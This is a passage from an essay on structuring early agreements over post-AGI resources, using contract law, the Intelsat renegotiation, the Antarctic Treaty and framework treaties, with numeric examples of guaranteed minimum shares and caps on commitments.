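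They could also use a standard, such as a promise to make "best efforts" to give the Dutch access promptly. An American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence", because it could judge performance by the publishing industry's norms. Another court refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. There are no established norms for access to advanced AI either, so a promise that the Dutch will get each model on the same day as American government agencies would be much easier to apply.

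The agreement could require renegotiation if, say, the price of computing power fell by 90 percent. But one side can negotiate politely for years and never agree. An arbitration tribunal once ruled that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree." O'Keefe proposes giving the stronger side a reason to settle by making it pay heavily if the talks fail. A large automatic payment might be worth more to the Dutch than any promise of good faith.

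Finally, the two sides could ask a third party to decide. A single technical expert is quick and cheap. A dispute board, usually three specialists who follow a project from the start, can deal with disagreements before they grow. Arbitration is slower, but courts in most countries will enforce its awards directly, while someone who wins an expert's ruling may have to sue to collect. O'Keefe warns against naming the expert in the contract, since that person may have died or developed a conflict of interest by the time a dispute arises. Naming a body that will choose the expert is safer.

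All five tools come mainly from settings where courts can make people pay. The Dutch couldn't send bailiffs to an American data centre, but they could stop servicing the machines. That threat would fail if the project no longer needed the machines, which is also when the Americans would most want to leave the deal.

### Interim terms with a deadline

The parties can set a date to renegotiate instead of waiting for a surprise. The satellite organisation Intelsat is an encouraging case. Its interim agreement of 1964 guaranteed the US a majority of votes, and in return the US promised to negotiate permanent terms later. That promise was mainly a concession to the Europeans, who expected to be in a stronger position once the American lead shrank.

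Talks began in February 1969. After a year of competing proposals, Japan and Australia offered a compromise that became the basis for an agreement. Intelsat's members agreed on the text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. According to Forethought, the agreement capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the US used the system. The American company that had managed Intelsat also lost that role, after a transition that ran until 1979.

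The US gave up its majority without a crisis, but by then it had most of what it wanted. It had chosen the type of satellite, which it considered the most important decision, and the system had reached every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had also expected from the start that its lead would shrink. Forethought points out that the US would be less willing to make this trade for AGI if its dominance were growing.

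Forethought's draft AGI treaty uses the same approach, with permanent arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Five years looks reasonable by ordinary standards, since Intelsat's members took four years from their first conference to the day their permanent terms took effect, but if AI were speeding up technology tenfold, those five years would contain about fifty years of change. The draft doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline, whereas Intelsat's interim terms continued.

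Moorhouse is more worried that the approaching deadline would set off a race for bargaining position, which could make the original deal collapse before it expires. Intelsat largely avoided this problem because the other members had no realistic way to race. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but found they didn't have the technology.

A guaranteed minimum that outlasts the deadline would reduce this danger. Suppose the two powers in the model start out equal but expect one of them to be a 99 percent favourite when they renegotiate. Without a guaranteed minimum, and with an even split of the remaining surplus, the stronger side would get about 9,560 units and the weaker side 440. Today that prospect is worth 2,052 units to each. If each keeps a permanent right to 20 percent, the stronger side can get at most 8,000, and the prospect is worth at least 4,000 to each. Each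 side would still prefer to be ahead at the deadline, but would lose much less by being behind.

The parties can also let the old terms continue unless they agree to change them. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctic resources would be worth. The treaty didn't expire at the review date, so nobody faced a sudden loss of rights. No member asked for a review when one became possible in 1991. But mining Antarctica was not close to being profitable, so the treaty has never been tested by a country with a great deal to gain from mining there.

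Moorhouse also suggests limiting an early deal to resources that the parties could use within about 20 years. They would then make fewer promises about things they don't understand. But the distant resources could be worth far more, so the parties might keep the deal on nearby resources while racing for the rest.

### A framework first and protocols later

Governments can also divide an agreement by subject. In a framework treaty, they agree on general aims, a permanent meeting of members and a way to adopt further agreements, usually called protocols. They then negotiate the protocols one at a time. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a framework treaty on the ozone layer, signed two years earlier, that set no binding limits on any chemical. The Antarctic Treaty's members took a similar route in 1991, when they added a protocol that bans mining.

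This would suit AI well in some respects. A framework signed now could create the institutions, give inspectors access to data centres and require members to share information about dangerous incidents. A protocol on space resources or the rights of digital minds could wait until the members understood those subjects better. They would not have to design a new organisation for each protocol, and a failed negotiation over one subject would leave the other agreements intact.

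The drawback is that joining a framework normally doesn't oblige a country to join its protocols. The US ratified the 1992 framework treaty on climate change, which set no binding targets, but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which did. A leading AI power could do the same, taking part in every meeting but refusing any protocol that required it to give something up. By agreeing to the framework first, countries that cared most about one protocol would have given up their best chance to bargain for it.

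To avoid this, the framework could contain a few obligations that members can't refuse later. A minimum share of new resources is a good candidate because it can be stated briefly and needs no further science. The framework could also make some benefits, such as permission to buy advanced chips, depend on joining the main protocols. But the more obligations the drafters include, the longer the first negotiation will take, and a framework's main advantage is that governments can sign it quickly.

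### Limits on bad deals

Parties that sign early may misunderstand what they are giving up, as the Russians who sold their privatisation vouchers did. One of several safeguards Moorhouse discusses is a test of understanding that people would have to pass before they could trade away future resources. It would be hard to agree on what the test should measure, and it doesn't suit governments well, since a country can't be told to wait until it passes.

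Another safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can commit. If nobody could stake more than 10 percent of their eventual claim, even the worst decision would leave them with 90 percent. Moorhouse also mentions a cap on the share of resources any one person may own, which would also prevent a few buyers from collecting everyone else's claims.

A cap on commitments can remove much of the benefit along with the danger. In Moorhouse's insurance example, Bob gives Annie 30 of his 100 units if resources turn out to be plentiful, and she gives him 8 of her 10 if they don't. Under a 10 percent cap, Annie could promise only 1 unit, and Bob would give her 3.75 in return at the same rate. Bob's certainty equivalent would rise from 31.6 to 32.5, which is about a quarter of his gain from the full deal, and Annie would keep only an eighth of hers.

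For the two powers, the same cap does much less harm. If they could settle only 10 percent of future resources in advance, they could still guarantee each side 5 percent. At even odds, that guarantee is worth 2,179 units to each side, compared with 100 for the race. Strongly risk-averse parties value avoiding near-total loss so much that even a small guarantee helps a lot. This suggests that governments could safely leave most resources undecided, as long as they made the small guarantee very hard to break.

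The last safeguard is a clause that voids a deal if it turns out to have been unwise. Courts already cancel contracts that someone signed under duress or because of a serious mistake, but bad judgement alone isn't enough. Moorhouse thinks future rules could be broader. For example, the parties could agree that a later, wiser AI model will decide whether the deal was ill-conceived, given what they could have known when they signed. They could also agree in advance on tests of fairness and rigour that the model must pass.

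Anyone who loses by a deal will be tempted to call it a mistake, and a powerful loser may get its way. A judge would have to distinguish a government that misunderstood the terms from one that understood them and now wishes it had gambled. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that whichever side pulls ahead will persuade the judge to void an even split and then take everything. With logarithmic utility and even odds of pulling ahead, the split is worth 3,381 units to each side instead of 5,000. That makes it worth less than the 20 percent floor with a contest for the rest.

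The parties could limit the damage by letting the judge revise the deal but not cancel it. If the judge could cut the weaker side's half to 20 percent but no lower, the same 10 percent risk would reduce the value of the split only to about 4,890 units.
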